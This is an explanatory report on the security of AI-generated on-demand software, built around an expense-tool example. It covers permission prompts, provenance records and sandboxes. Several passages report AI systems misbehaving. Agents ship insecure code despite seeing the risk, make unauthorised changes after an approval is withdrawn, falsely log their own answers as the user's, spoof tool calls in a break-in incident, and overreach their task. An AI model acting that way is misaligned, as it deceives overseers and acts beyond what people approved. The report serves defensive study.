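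The runtime errors are the most solid of these findings, since each one happened when a program was run. The gap between 9.3% for the AI programs and 2.6% for the human ones probably exaggerates the difference, because the contest had already accepted the human programs. After adjusting for program length and the share of tests passed, the researchers still found that AI authorship roughly doubled the odds of a runtime error.

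On-demand software is usually an unreviewed first attempt, so it is more like the functions and contest programs than the pull requests. Comparisons of AI and human code on those two kinds of task had mixed results. The AI code had more security weaknesses in Python and Java and more runtime errors in C++, while the human code had more of the severe memory errors in C and did worse on the other two C++ measures in the table. All the models in the table are now old.

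### Whether newer models do better

Deng and colleagues tested newer models on 70 of the flaws from their audit. They restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature. They did this three times under each of eight set-ups. The baseline set-up used GPT-5.6-Terra, OpenAI's middle model of that generation, with a short request of the kind a non-expert might type.

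| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra, short request | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 26.2% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

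The eighth set-up, a request for well-structured code, made little difference. The middle model did much better than the weak one, but the strongest did no better than the middle one; their results differed by a single run in 210. A few words about production helped far more. The detailed request made things worse, apparently because the agent followed the technical instructions literally and used less judgment. These percentages are not failure rates for ordinary work, because every task was one that an earlier agent had failed.

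In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw came back, the agent had noted the risk in its working record but delivered the insecure code anyway. It often added a warning or a code comment instead of a fix, and someone who doesn't read the code may never see the comment. In 22% of cases, three attempts at the same request produced both safe and unsafe code.

Mawson reports an older test of 12 coding agents on 186 tasks, in which adding security warnings to the tasks helped little. In that test, 57% of the solutions from an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 worked, but only 11.8% were secure. Deng and colleagues' production request may have helped because newer models respond better to such hints, or because the tasks were different.

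Improta and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks from a set they had chosen because earlier code for them had caused trouble. Their tools found defects in about two-thirds of its answers and security weaknesses in about a third. The old problems have not disappeared, but these results can't show how much rarer they have become, because the tasks were unusually hard. The evidence covers models only up to GPT-5.6 and Opus 4.8. Among those models, choosing a very weak one is clearly a mistake, but paying for the strongest doesn't clearly improve security.

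### Packages that do not exist

The expense tool will probably use a few shared packages, for instance to read PDF receipts. The generator may invent the name of one of them, and an attacker could then register that name, as Khachaturov described. Registering such names is called *slopsquatting*, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) traces to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

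*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often models invent package names. Churilov put 39,969 programming requests to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. In November he checked the package names in their answers against PyPI and npm, the public registries for Python and JavaScript packages. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of all package mentions were invented. The problem was worse in Python, where between 1 in 26 and 1 in 17 answers, depending on the model, named at least one package that didn't exist.

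An earlier version of the paper reported higher rates because it counted some correct code as wrong. A Python package can have one name in the registry and a different name when a program imports it, and the earlier version counted some of these import names as invented.

Commercial models have made little progress since 2024 in avoiding the names of packages that don't exist. That year, Spracklen and colleagues found that these models invented package names at an average rate of 5.2%, with the best model at 3.59%. Openly downloadable models averaged 21.7% then, but the one that Churilov tested, DeepSeek V3.2, has caught up with the commercial models at 4.8%. Churilov didn't test agents that look packages up before naming them, which could avoid the problem.

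An invented package name does no harm until somebody registers it, because the installation fails and the agent or the user tries something else. Of the 2,282 names the models invented, 25 had been registered about six months later. At least one of those packages contained malware, and Churilov did not inspect most of the others. At least 23 other names the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages before the registries removed them.

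So the average invented name is unlikely to be a trap. But an attacker can choose names that come up often, and all five models invented the same 104. (Churilov's list of such names was public by accident for six months. Only one of the 104 was registered in that time, and the package was empty.)

Checking that a package exists does not show that it is safe. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a user's own computer, partly with requests meant to bait them. Half the package names the models got wrong were already on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes, so installing them would succeed.

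### Planted instructions and compromised generators

*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) relays the results of a test by researchers at an Israeli start-up of what agents do with names they find in documentation. The researchers scanned 6,214 websites of defence contractors and large companies for llms.txt files, which sites publish to guide AI models. On 120 sites, or about 2%, the file pointed to a package or web domain that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names and put up harmless packages that reported back when a machine ran them. The first report came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen followed. The agents involved included Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

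The companies had published those files themselves, and nobody had planted anything in them. An attacker who claimed the names could still have run code on the companies' machines. The generator of the expense tool could run into the same problem if it read the expense system's help page to learn how to submit a claim. The experiment shows that this attack route works, but not how often, because nobody knows how many agents read the same files and installed nothing.

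Nobody has measured how many generators in use are compromised either. Roesner and Kohno showed in the laboratory that contamination can persist in agents that rewrite themselves, but a laboratory result can't establish how common that is in practice. Surveys of finished code are a poor way to find out, because a careful attacker would make the flaw look like an ordinary omission, and tests can miss behaviour that needs a particular trigger. If a tampered model had left out an access check in one of the 200 audited apps, Deng and colleagues would probably have recorded the omission as another hidden security rule that the generator had missed.

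## What does a person's approval of generated code cover?

The most common safeguard against these failures is to ask the person before the code does anything. The assistant shows a *permission prompt*, such as "Run python3 expenses.py?" or "Allow access to your mailbox?", and waits for approval. How much that approval protects the person depends on what they understood when they gave it and whether the program does what they agreed to.

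### What the prompt shows

Both of those prompts name a command or a resource, but the person cares about the purpose, which is to find this year's receipts, file one claim and leave everything else alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 user reports about AI agents and files, gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The prompt looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever unread code the script contains.

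Most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line. But according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a few products show a before-and-after comparison when an agent edits a file, or a plan in ordinary language before the agent starts work.

Naming a resource also doesn't specify how the program will use it. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they were asked while staying within their permissions. An expense tool with access to a mailbox could tidy it as well as search it. Refusing a request doesn't always help, because agents often look for another way to do the same thing. That is useful if the person objected only to the use of a particular file, but not if they objected to what the agent was trying to do.

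Browsers have had this problem for years. Robin Berjon's *Web Tiles*, an essay proposing a safer kind of web page, argues that fifteen years of standards workshops on permissions and consent have established only that this approach is a poor way to give web pages more power. People approve access that they know they don't understand and couldn't monitor if they did, which Berjon thinks teaches them helplessness. Berjon would rather build pages that can't contact the network once loaded, so that they can safely handle private data. The essay argues from experience and reports no measurements.

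### How people answer

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

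The same post describes a more telling experiment. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

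Auto mode, an automatic check that Anthropic sells as part of its product, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so human approval would have added very little to the automatic check. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful than someone protecting a real mailbox. But they were professional testers, and the dangerous command was in plain view, which it would not be inside a generated script. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, so many people will soon see far fewer prompts.

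Neither reviewing code carefully nor knowing about the risks seems to make developers much more careful about approving an agent's actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of security incidents or bad practices involving agents were more likely to approve this way (70%) than those who hadn't (43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents. The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported. But developers can read the commands they approve, so users who can't are unlikely to do better.

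One response is to accept that people will click through prompts and to limit what each click allows. In a study of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The paper tested ConLeash, a system that limits each "Always Allow" to a particular boundary, whereas the ordinary version unlocks the whole tool. A user who hurriedly approved the expense tool might then give it access to only one folder of receipts.

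### When the action differs from the approval

Even when a user reviews an action carefully before approving it, the product can do something else. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026; first released in July, revised in November) examined seventeen security advisories, which are vendors' notices of flaws they have fixed, for Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In every case, the product could act beyond what the user's approval or a standing rule allowed.

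In twelve of the seventeen, nothing changed between the approval and the action. Cursor displayed a command but hid its arguments, the details that determine what a command does. OpenClaw could run a command in a different folder from the one the user had approved it for. Claude Code could replace an add-on fixed at an exact version with the latest code from a branch of the same name.

In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts it depended on had changed. In one of these, which closely resembles on-demand software, a user approved running a script, its contents changed, and OpenClaw ran the new contents under the old approval. The same could happen whenever a model regenerates a tool. If permission attaches to the name "expenses.py", it carries over to code written after the person said yes.

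The advisories show that products in real use had these gaps, but not how often the gaps affected anyone. Thirteen of the seventeen concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro chose which cases to include and how to classify them.

Approval can also fall short when the software works as its makers intended. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested an attack that splits a payment into pieces small enough to need no approval. The attack succeeded every time without a limit on the total, and never with one. For example, an expense tool allowed to file claims under $50 without asking could file thirty of them.

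### Checking the approval at the last moment

Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorization*. The service that makes a change, here the employer's expense system, applies it only if, at that moment, a complete and current justification covers that exact change. A justification has up to five parts, and the first and fourth in this table are always required.

| Part | What it establishes | For the expense claim |
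|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact action | The person approved a claim for $1,240 and has not withdrawn the approval |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The set of receipts is the same |
| Dependencies | Earlier steps have finished | The search for receipts is complete |
| Binding | The request matches the approved action | The amount, payee and attachments are the same |
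| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled or replaced this route to the action | The person has not stopped this run of the tool |

Suppose the person approves the $1,240 claim at ten o'clock. Two minutes later, before the tool submits it, a hotel emails a second copy of a $180 invoice. The tool recalculates and arrives at $1,420. A general permission to "submit the expense claim" would let the new amount through. Under commit-time authorization, the case would go like this:

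1. At ten o'clock, the approval service records the exact claim, including the amount, the payee and a digital fingerprint of the contents.
2. The tool asks to submit $1,420 and passes on the identifier of the approval. It can carry the identifier but cannot create or alter an approval.
3. A trusted monitor collects signed statements from the services that know the facts. The approval service confirms that the approval is still live, and the mail service reports whether the receipts have changed.
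4. The monitor compares the request with the approved claim. The amounts differ, so it refuses, and the expense system files nothing.
5. The tool can now ask the person to approve $1,420. If they agree, the expense system repeats the check in the same indivisible step as the filing, which leaves no gap in which the facts could change.

The last step is harder when different organisations run the approval service and the expense system, because neither can freeze the other's records. In that case, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for that exact claim, and the expense system uses it up as it files the claim. If the person withdraws approval after the service issues the reservation, the claim can still go through until the reservation expires.

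All the parts must also belong to the same approval. Suppose the person approves $1,240, a new receipt arrives, and they approve $1,240 again but then withdraw the second approval. Only the first approval is still live, and it rests on the old receipts. A system that checked each part separately could combine the first approval's live status with the second's match to the current receipts, and file a claim that no valid approval covers. Santos-Grueiro's computer-checked proofs rule this out if the services issue their statements honestly. So far this mixing has appeared only in tests built to produce it.

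Santos-Grueiro also tested whether AI agents would notice such changes without enforcement. Five models each completed 36 runs in which someone withdrew an approval or changed a relevant fact partway through. Without being notified, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change to finish the task in 25 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. When the service notified them, those numbers fell to one and zero. Two openly downloadable models improved less. A finished program is worse off than any of these agents because it cannot respond to a notice unless its code checks for one. The enforced version allowed no unauthorised changes, but that result was guaranteed because it applied the same rule that the researchers used for scoring.

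This works even if the generated code isn't trustworthy, which makes it attractive for on-demand software. But the expense system has to take part, every submission has to pass through it, and somebody has to list the facts each approval depends on. If the list omits a relevant fact, changes to that fact will get through, but including irrelevant facts causes pointless refusals. In one set of Santos-Grueiro's tests, each approval depended on the whole record, and a change to a field the agent had never read caused three or four refusals per model. An approval that depended on the whole mailbox would lapse with every new email, and the person would soon be clicking through prompts again.

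The check also can't catch a bad approval. If the second invoice had arrived before ten o'clock and the person had approved $1,420 without noticing the duplicate, every part of the justification would have been valid.

### Taking permissions back

The tool may still have access to the mailbox after it has filed the claim. Santos-Grueiro's *Lingering Authority* (2026) deals with permissions that outlast the reason for granting them. The paper's system, PORTICO, sits between an AI agent and its tools and follows a written *task contract* that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request and what it may never have.

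In the paper's main example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it asks for the second file, PORTICO finds a matching rule in the contract and issues temporary handles, a form of capability, for reading and editing that file. After the agent makes its change, PORTICO runs the tests itself and, when they pass, removes the handles before the agent's next step. PORTICO refuses the old handles if the agent presents them later. Only trusted events can close or extend the permission, so the agent cannot do either by announcing that it has finished. For the expense tool, the trusted event could be the expense system's confirmation that it has received the claim.

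Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions but never took them back. PORTICO rejected all ten later attempts to reuse a permission, and the other version allowed all ten. This result was almost inevitable, so it confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't show how often agents misuse old access in practice. PORTICO also inherits any mistake in the contract. And an agent that loses access to a mailbox still has the information it read there.

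Revoking access is harder when one program has passed it to another. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) shows that two systems can have identical permissions today and still need opposite decisions after the same revocation. Suppose an employer gives an assistant access to the expense system, and the assistant passes that access to a tool it wrote. In a second office, the employer has also approved the tool directly. Both tools can now file claims. If the employer withdraws the assistant's access, the first tool must stop, but the second may continue. A list of current permissions would not distinguish them, so the system has to record who granted each permission.

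A language model's memory is a poor place to keep that record. Choi and colleagues tested four models on 16 pairs of cases, giving them short extracts from the history of such grants. The two cases in each pair needed opposite answers. No model got more than two pairs right, but when a trusted system also supplied the current decision, each model got 15 or 16.

### Overseeing the purpose instead

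These mechanisms hold a program to what the person approved but don't help the person judge whether to approve it. Some people think a user can judge this without reading code, by testing what the program does and questioning the reasons for its design.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes having AI models build a whole mobile app. Lumbroso, a computer scientist, knew what the app was for but didn't know the programming language or the platform. The models gave a reason for every design choice and sent back screenshots. Lumbroso tried each task the app was meant to support and stated corrections as principles. For instance, one screen had to be readable at a glance because people would look at it for only a second.

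An explanation may exist only to win approval, so Lumbroso wants every important choice to come with the condition that would have reversed it. For the expense tool, the explanation might be that it included a December purchase because the receipt is dated January, and that it would leave the purchase out if the employer goes by purchase date. Someone who can't program can check the employer's rule and give the tool a made-up receipt to see whether it behaves as described. Lumbroso also proposes a more formal version, in which a second reader uses only the record to predict what the model would choose if the task changed, and someone then gives the model the changed task to check the prediction.

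The evidence for this approach is thin. It is mainly one expert's account of their own projects, with no comparison group, and Lumbroso acknowledges that a skilled person with a capable model might have done as well with any method. Nobody has yet run the formal test. The reversal conditions are also hard to get right. When Lumbroso audited ten from real use, all ten described how much work it would take to change course instead of what would justify doing so. Lumbroso also cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Reasons that a person never tests could therefore make oversight worse.

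Anthropic's figures offer some indirect support for having people oversee the purpose of software. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently engage with a description of what the software will do. Many of those rejections may only mean that the user wanted something different, but a person overseeing the purpose ought to catch that mismatch.

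Generated code can also fail to serve the purpose of the request. *Beyond Prompt-to-App* (Kadir, Liow and colleagues, 2026) traces six attempts to build classroom apps, made from three accounts during a workshop for teachers. One request was for an app that would discuss originality and AI use with students and help them think critically. The system classified the request as "retrieval practice" and produced flashcards for recalling facts, under a title that still matched the request. The app scored 95 on an automatic check of its packaging and security, which required 60 to pass.

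Four of the other attempts, all from one account, produced no usable app. The stored error messages used the platform's internal terms, such as "reflection journal", without explaining what the teacher should change. The system had also logged its requests for clarification as "answered" when it had supplied the answers itself, so anyone reading the log could have concluded that a teacher had confirmed the design.

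Six attempts are too few to show how common such failures are. Kadir and colleagues also never ran the apps or interviewed the teachers, and some of them had helped develop the system. But their records document a case where a program passed its technical checks after its purpose had changed. They suggest showing the user which parts of a request the system kept, altered or dropped, but have not built this.

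A teacher who opened the flashcard app would probably have seen within a minute that it was the wrong app. A trial run of the expense tool might also reveal an expense claimed twice, but not a planted line of code that forwards invoices to a stranger.

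## What can a record of the code's origin prove?

A line of code planted in the expense tool to forward invoices might be discovered only months later, when a stranger uses one of them. An investigator would then want to know which model wrote the tool, what it had read beforehand, and whether the file on the laptop is still the one the model produced. A *provenance record* lists the generator, its inputs and tools, the checks the code passed and the time. How much it proves depends on who made each entry and whether anyone else can check it.

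### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A *hash* is a short string that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file changes the hash completely. Finding two files with the same hash should be practically impossible, so a hash identifies one exact version of a program. You can't tell from the hash who wrote the program or what it does.

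Code signing is one use of a *digital signature*, which ties a statement to a private key that only the signer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but a valid signature doesn't prove that the statement is true. Someone who steals the private key can also sign with it, and whoever checks the signature must learn from another source whose key it is.

An *attestation* combines the two in a signed statement about a file with a particular hash. in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, part of an open framework for such statements, gives it three main parts. The subject lists the files and their hashes, the predicate type identifies the kind of claim, and the predicate contains the claim itself. For the expense tool, the subject might be expenses.py with its hash, and the predicate might be that a certain model wrote it at 9:58 on Tuesday. If anyone edits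 the file, its hash changes and the attestation no longer covers it. Approvals can use hashes in the same way. If OpenClaw had tied each approval to a script's hash, the old approval would not have covered the changed script that Santos-Grueiro described.

### How the statements form a chain

A commercial app goes through several steps before it reaches a user, and a different organisation may vouch for each. The build service signs a statement that it made the app, with hash B, from source code with hash A. A testing service signs a statement that the file with hash B passed its tests. The user's computer checks both statements before installing the app. If an attacker swaps the app for another after the tests, the replacement's hash will match neither statement.

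The in-toto framework supplies the format for these statements, and anyone can propose new kinds. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what they must contain and how hard they must be to forge. At Build Level 1, a record exists but is trivial to fake. At Level 2, a hosted build service makes and signs the record. At Level 3, the service also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from any step the customer controls. The equivalent for on-demand software would be a signing key that neither the model nor the code it writes can reach.

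SLSA (2025) announced its current version, 1.2, in November 2025. Version 1.2 adds a Source Track, which covers how people write, review and manage source code. The main in-toto specification is stable at version 1.0, according to in-toto's *Specifications*. The in-toto attestation framework is developed separately and has reached release 1.2.0, according to the release notes in GitLab's *Go*, an automated update request.

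SLSA doesn't fit on-demand software well. It defines source as something "directly authored or reviewed by persons" and traces a program's history no further back than that. If a model writes an expense tool and nobody reads the code, that code doesn't qualify as source. One could instead treat the person's request as the source and the model as the build process. The record would then cover the step from request to code, where the tool's mistakes arise.

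### A record for the expense tool

The table shows what a full record for the expense tool might hold. Only a few of its entries are easy for an outsider to check.

| Entry | Who can vouch for it | What a false entry would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The company that runs the model | The advertised model, when a cheaper one wrote the code |
| Request | The person, and the service that received it | The person's sentence without the instructions the service added |
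| Material read | Logging software that the model can't alter | Nine emails, without the tenth that held a planted instruction |
| Tools used | The same logging software | No mention of a package the agent installed |
| Code hash | Anyone who has the file | The hash of an earlier draft |
| Checks passed | Whoever ran each check | A pass for a test that never ran |
| Permissions granted | The mail service and the expense system | "Read only", when the tool could also send mail |
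| Time | An independent log | A date before a known flaw came to light |

The code hash is the safest entry in the record to trust, because anyone with the file can recalculate it. The model's name is among the hardest to check. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could secretly save money, such as sending requests to a smaller model at busy times or reducing the amount of reasoning. A receipt signed by the provider doesn't prove which model ran, because the provider's own honesty is in question.

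An investigator looking for prompt injection would need a list of the material the model read, and that list can easily be incomplete. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose keeping the logs and the signing key out of the agent's reach. They cite a review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The reviewers found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so an agent's own account of what it did is poor evidence. But even a reliable logger records only what passes through it. If the model fetched a web page by some other route, the log would omit that page and still have a valid signature.

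No single party can vouch for everything in the table, so a sound record would need several signers. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a system that requires signed statements from several services before an agent can release new software. The testing service, the code reviewer and the security scanner each sign only their own findings. Each statement includes an identifier for the release and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse an old one. If any statement is missing or expired, the system refuses the release.

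A public log helps show when a record was made. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026) describes storing records of AI-assisted changes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite. The ledger protects an entry only after it is added, so a person could still submit a fabricated one.

Working out the origin of code afterwards is much less reliable than recording it at the time. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (2026) tested whether general-purpose language models could tell AI-written code from human code. GPT-5-mini did well, but several others gave nearly every sample the same answer. An investigator also needs to know which release of which model wrote the code, and *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) points out that such detectors can't identify this. A watermark, a hidden pattern the provider puts into the code, could identify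 it, but the watermark has to survive someone renaming the variables or having another model rewrite the program.

### What existing formats record

The best-supported format for recording the origin of model-written code is Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard from January 2026. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's coding agent Jules among its supporters. A record can show which lines of a file came from a model, which model it was, and where to find the conversation. Most of this is optional, and the shortest valid record in the specification shows only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a certain file. The format has no field for a signature. The hash in its examples, murmur3, is fast and helps track code as it moves between files, but it doesn't prevent deliberate forgery. The specification explicitly lists judging code quality as a non-goal.

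Kainan and Hershman of the software company JFrog published a fuller design in October 2026. It wraps a summary of the work in a signed in-toto statement and includes the hash of each full session log. The statement must name an accountable owner and the software around the model, but need not name the model. They describe the parts of the system but do not report one in operation. Neither their format nor Agent Trace has a standard field for the permissions a finished program receives, although both allow extra data.

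Some small open-source tools already sign records of code's origin. Records signed by agentdiff include the agent's name, the model, an excerpt of the prompt and the line numbers. Patchwork can write agent sessions as in-toto statements, though version 0.6.9 left this off by default because the format was still changing. Both tools attach their records to a project's commits. A script that an assistant writes in a chat, runs once and deletes has no commit, so these tools would miss much on-demand software.

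### Why nobody can repeat the generation

The usual independent check on a build is to repeat it. In a *reproducible build*, the same source and tools always produce an identical file, so a second party can rebuild the program and compare hashes. SLSA calls a build "verified reproducible" when two or more independent services get the same result. The services have to be independent because an attacker who can break into one could break into others that run the same software.

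This check doesn't work on generated code, for the same reason that Wheeler's compiler test doesn't. A model often writes a different program when given the same request again, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. According to *Protocol-Driven Development* (He and Yu, 2026), such programs can also differ in the packages they use and the ways they fail.

Switching off random choice doesn't fully solve the problem because, as Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable*, the arithmetic itself varies. Computers round after each step, so the order of a sum can affect the answer. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model does billions of such sums, and their order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the service is handling at once. The difference is usually too small to matter, but if two next words are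 almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and every later word may then differ.

The simplest alternative is to store the program. A hundred-line program takes up a few kilobytes, and anyone can later check that a copy is identical to the one that ran. A stored copy doesn't show whether a model wrote it, or which one.

Specialised hardware can supply some of that evidence. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor that can sign a statement about which software ran inside it, and sometimes about the inputs and outputs. *KNOX* (2026) uses such hardware to sign every step of an agent's run, including each model call. The user then has to trust the chip maker's keys and design rather than the provider's word for what happened. Song adds that this limits the method to certain chips, excluding others such as Google's TPUs.

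### Proving a compilation, and proving a generation

A proof can replace trust in the hardware. A *zero-knowledge virtual machine* is a simulated computer that runs a program and produces a mathematical proof that it ran correctly. "Zero-knowledge" means that such a proof can keep the program's data secret. Ron and Monperrus (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, used one in February 2026 to prove which source code a compiled program came from:

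1. The two sides agree on a compiler and record its hash.
2. The producer runs that compiler inside the virtual machine, which records every instruction and change to memory.
3. The virtual machine issues a receipt with the proof, the hash of the source and the compiled code.
4. The recipient hashes the source they were shown, compares it with the receipt and checks the proof against the agreed compiler.

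The method worked on all 252 programs that Ron and Monperrus tried, of which 200 were randomly generated and 52 were files from OpenSSL and libsodium, two widely used cryptography libraries. On the library files, they also tried swapping the compiler, altering the source, altering the output and reusing an old receipt, and the check caught every attempt.

The method is still slow. The median random program took 0.009 seconds to compile normally and 79 seconds with a proof. Checking the proof took about 50 seconds, long enough to recompile the program more than 5,000 times, so the method is useful mainly when the recipient can't recreate the build. Ron and Monperrus used a small teaching compiler and picked library files that it could handle, so they did not test the method on larger software. The proof also shows only that the agreed compiler ran, so it would still be valid if that compiler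 contained Thompson's back door.

The proof begins with finished source code, which is its larger limitation for on-demand software. It would be the same whether the code came from a person, a model, or a model following a planted instruction. An expense tool in Python may never go through this kind of compilation.

Solberg's *Sable* covers the earlier step by proving that a particular openly available model produced an exact text from an exact prompt. To avoid the rounding problem, Solberg converted the model to whole-number arithmetic, and the provider has to serve that version. For a 32-billion-parameter model, proving a 4,096-token request (a few thousand words) took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about 6 cents. The converted model is somewhat less accurate, and its top choice for the next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. The proof would gradually leak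 the weights of a secret model. Anthropic's FlashProve, as Solberg describes it, keeps the weights hidden, but by default each proof checks only one token.

Song's system, which is for secret models running with ordinary arithmetic, checks a random sample of the work. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. That may be acceptable for catching a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, since nearly all of the sampled work would then be wrong. It gives little protection against someone who adds one line to a program, and Song lists small changes to the output among the things the system doesn't prevent.

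### Origin is not correctness

Even a perfect record would not make the expense tool correct. If the tool claimed for one hotel stay twice, the claim would be wrong even if every entry in the record, from the model's version to the hash, were true. The makers of these systems mostly accept this. SLSA's documentation lists code quality and deliberately malicious producers among the things SLSA doesn't cover. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating signed provenance as proof that software meets its requirements or is safe.

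He and Yu go further and would accept a program because it satisfies a precise set of rules, whoever or whatever wrote it. If someone could write down everything the expense tool must and must not do, and check all of it, the tool's origin would hardly matter. But tests cover only some cases, and a compromised generator might write code that misbehaves only in the others. He and Yu also need records, because a test result is worthless unless it belongs to the program that is about to run. Their "evidence chain" links each program to its test results and to the decision to accept it. Tying test results to exact code may be the most valuable use of a record, even though the record doesn't improve the tests.

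Records are also useful after something goes wrong. If the expense tool forwards invoices when it shouldn't, an investigator with a list of the emails the model read has only those emails to check for a planted instruction. If the list is complete and no email on it contains one, a mistake or a compromised generator becomes a more likely cause.

A recall works in the other direction, from a known fault to the programs that may have it. In Kainan and Hershman's design, an organisation that learns of a compromised tool or model can search its logs for the tool or model's name to find the affected work. The same search could find programs that installed a package later exposed as malware. Recalls need a searchable collection of records, which a person with a dozen scripts on a laptop probably doesn't have. Nobody can recall a program that has already run and deleted itself, although its owner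 could still correct the claim it filed.

Records can also help divide responsibility. They might show that the person asked for read-only access and the assistant requested more, or that the service added an instruction the person never saw. Entries naming an owner or reviewer need more caution. The person's login may appear as the owner of the expense tool even though they couldn't read its code, and a listed reviewer may have signed off without looking closely.

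An employer could refuse to run any program without a valid record. Kainan and Hershman would block a release if the record is missing or wrong. They warn that GitHub counts a skipped check as a pass, so a careless set-up would let through programs it should stop. A strict rule would stop a script that arrived as an email attachment, or one that somebody altered after the tests. It would not stop a harmful program that an approved assistant wrote because of a planted instruction, since that program's record would be genuine.

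### The privacy cost

A log detailed enough for an investigation is also a detailed record of the user. For the expense tool, it could include the request, the text of every email the model opened and the model's reasoning about them. The log would then hold a second copy of a year's travel records, and perhaps of medical bills that the search turned up by accident. If the employer keeps the log, it may learn far more about the user than it would have from the expense claim.

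Existing formats handle this differently. agentdiff puts an excerpt of the prompt in the project's permanent history, where anyone with a copy of the project can read it. Agent Trace can store a link to the conversation instead. The provider can then delete the text, but the link may no longer work when an investigator needs it. Kainan and Hershman suggest that the signed summary can outlast logs that an organisation deletes for privacy reasons. The summary would still list the model and the owner, but nobody could check it against the deleted log, which might have contained the only mention of the planted email.

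Storing only the hash of a request does not always keep the request private. Requests are often short enough to guess, so someone who suspects that a colleague typed "total my fertility clinic receipts" can hash that sentence and check whether the result matches the stored hash. Adding a long random value to the request before hashing prevents this, as long as the value stays secret.

The expense tool's record could avoid much of the problem by storing an identifier and a protected hash for each email instead of its text. The emails would stay in the person's mailbox, where an investigator could read them with the person's permission. If someone deleted the planted email, the investigator couldn't read it, but the record would still show that the model had read a message that is now missing.

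## How can generated code be kept to the access it was given?

A record of the expense tool's origin helps an investigator after the tool has sent invoices to a stranger. Limiting what the tool can reach could stop it from sending them, whether the faulty code came from a mistake, a planted instruction or a compromised generator.

Limits are also easier to check than programs. A model writes a new tool for each request, and nobody has time to examine them all. The same limits can apply to millions of tools, so experts can take the time to examine those limits closely. A *mediator* enforces them. It is a fixed, trusted component that generated code must go through to affect anything outside itself. It is hard to design a mediator that allows everything the task needs and nothing else.

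### What a sandbox blocks

The three common kinds of sandbox differ in where the boundary lies and what an attacker must break to cross it.

| Sandbox | How it works | What it blocks | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The program gets its own view of files, processes and network but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system | Files and programs outside the container, unless someone shares them | A flaw in the shared kernel |
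| Small virtual machine | The program runs on a simulated computer with its own kernel | The same, plus most attacks on the real computer's kernel | A flaw in the software that simulates the computer |
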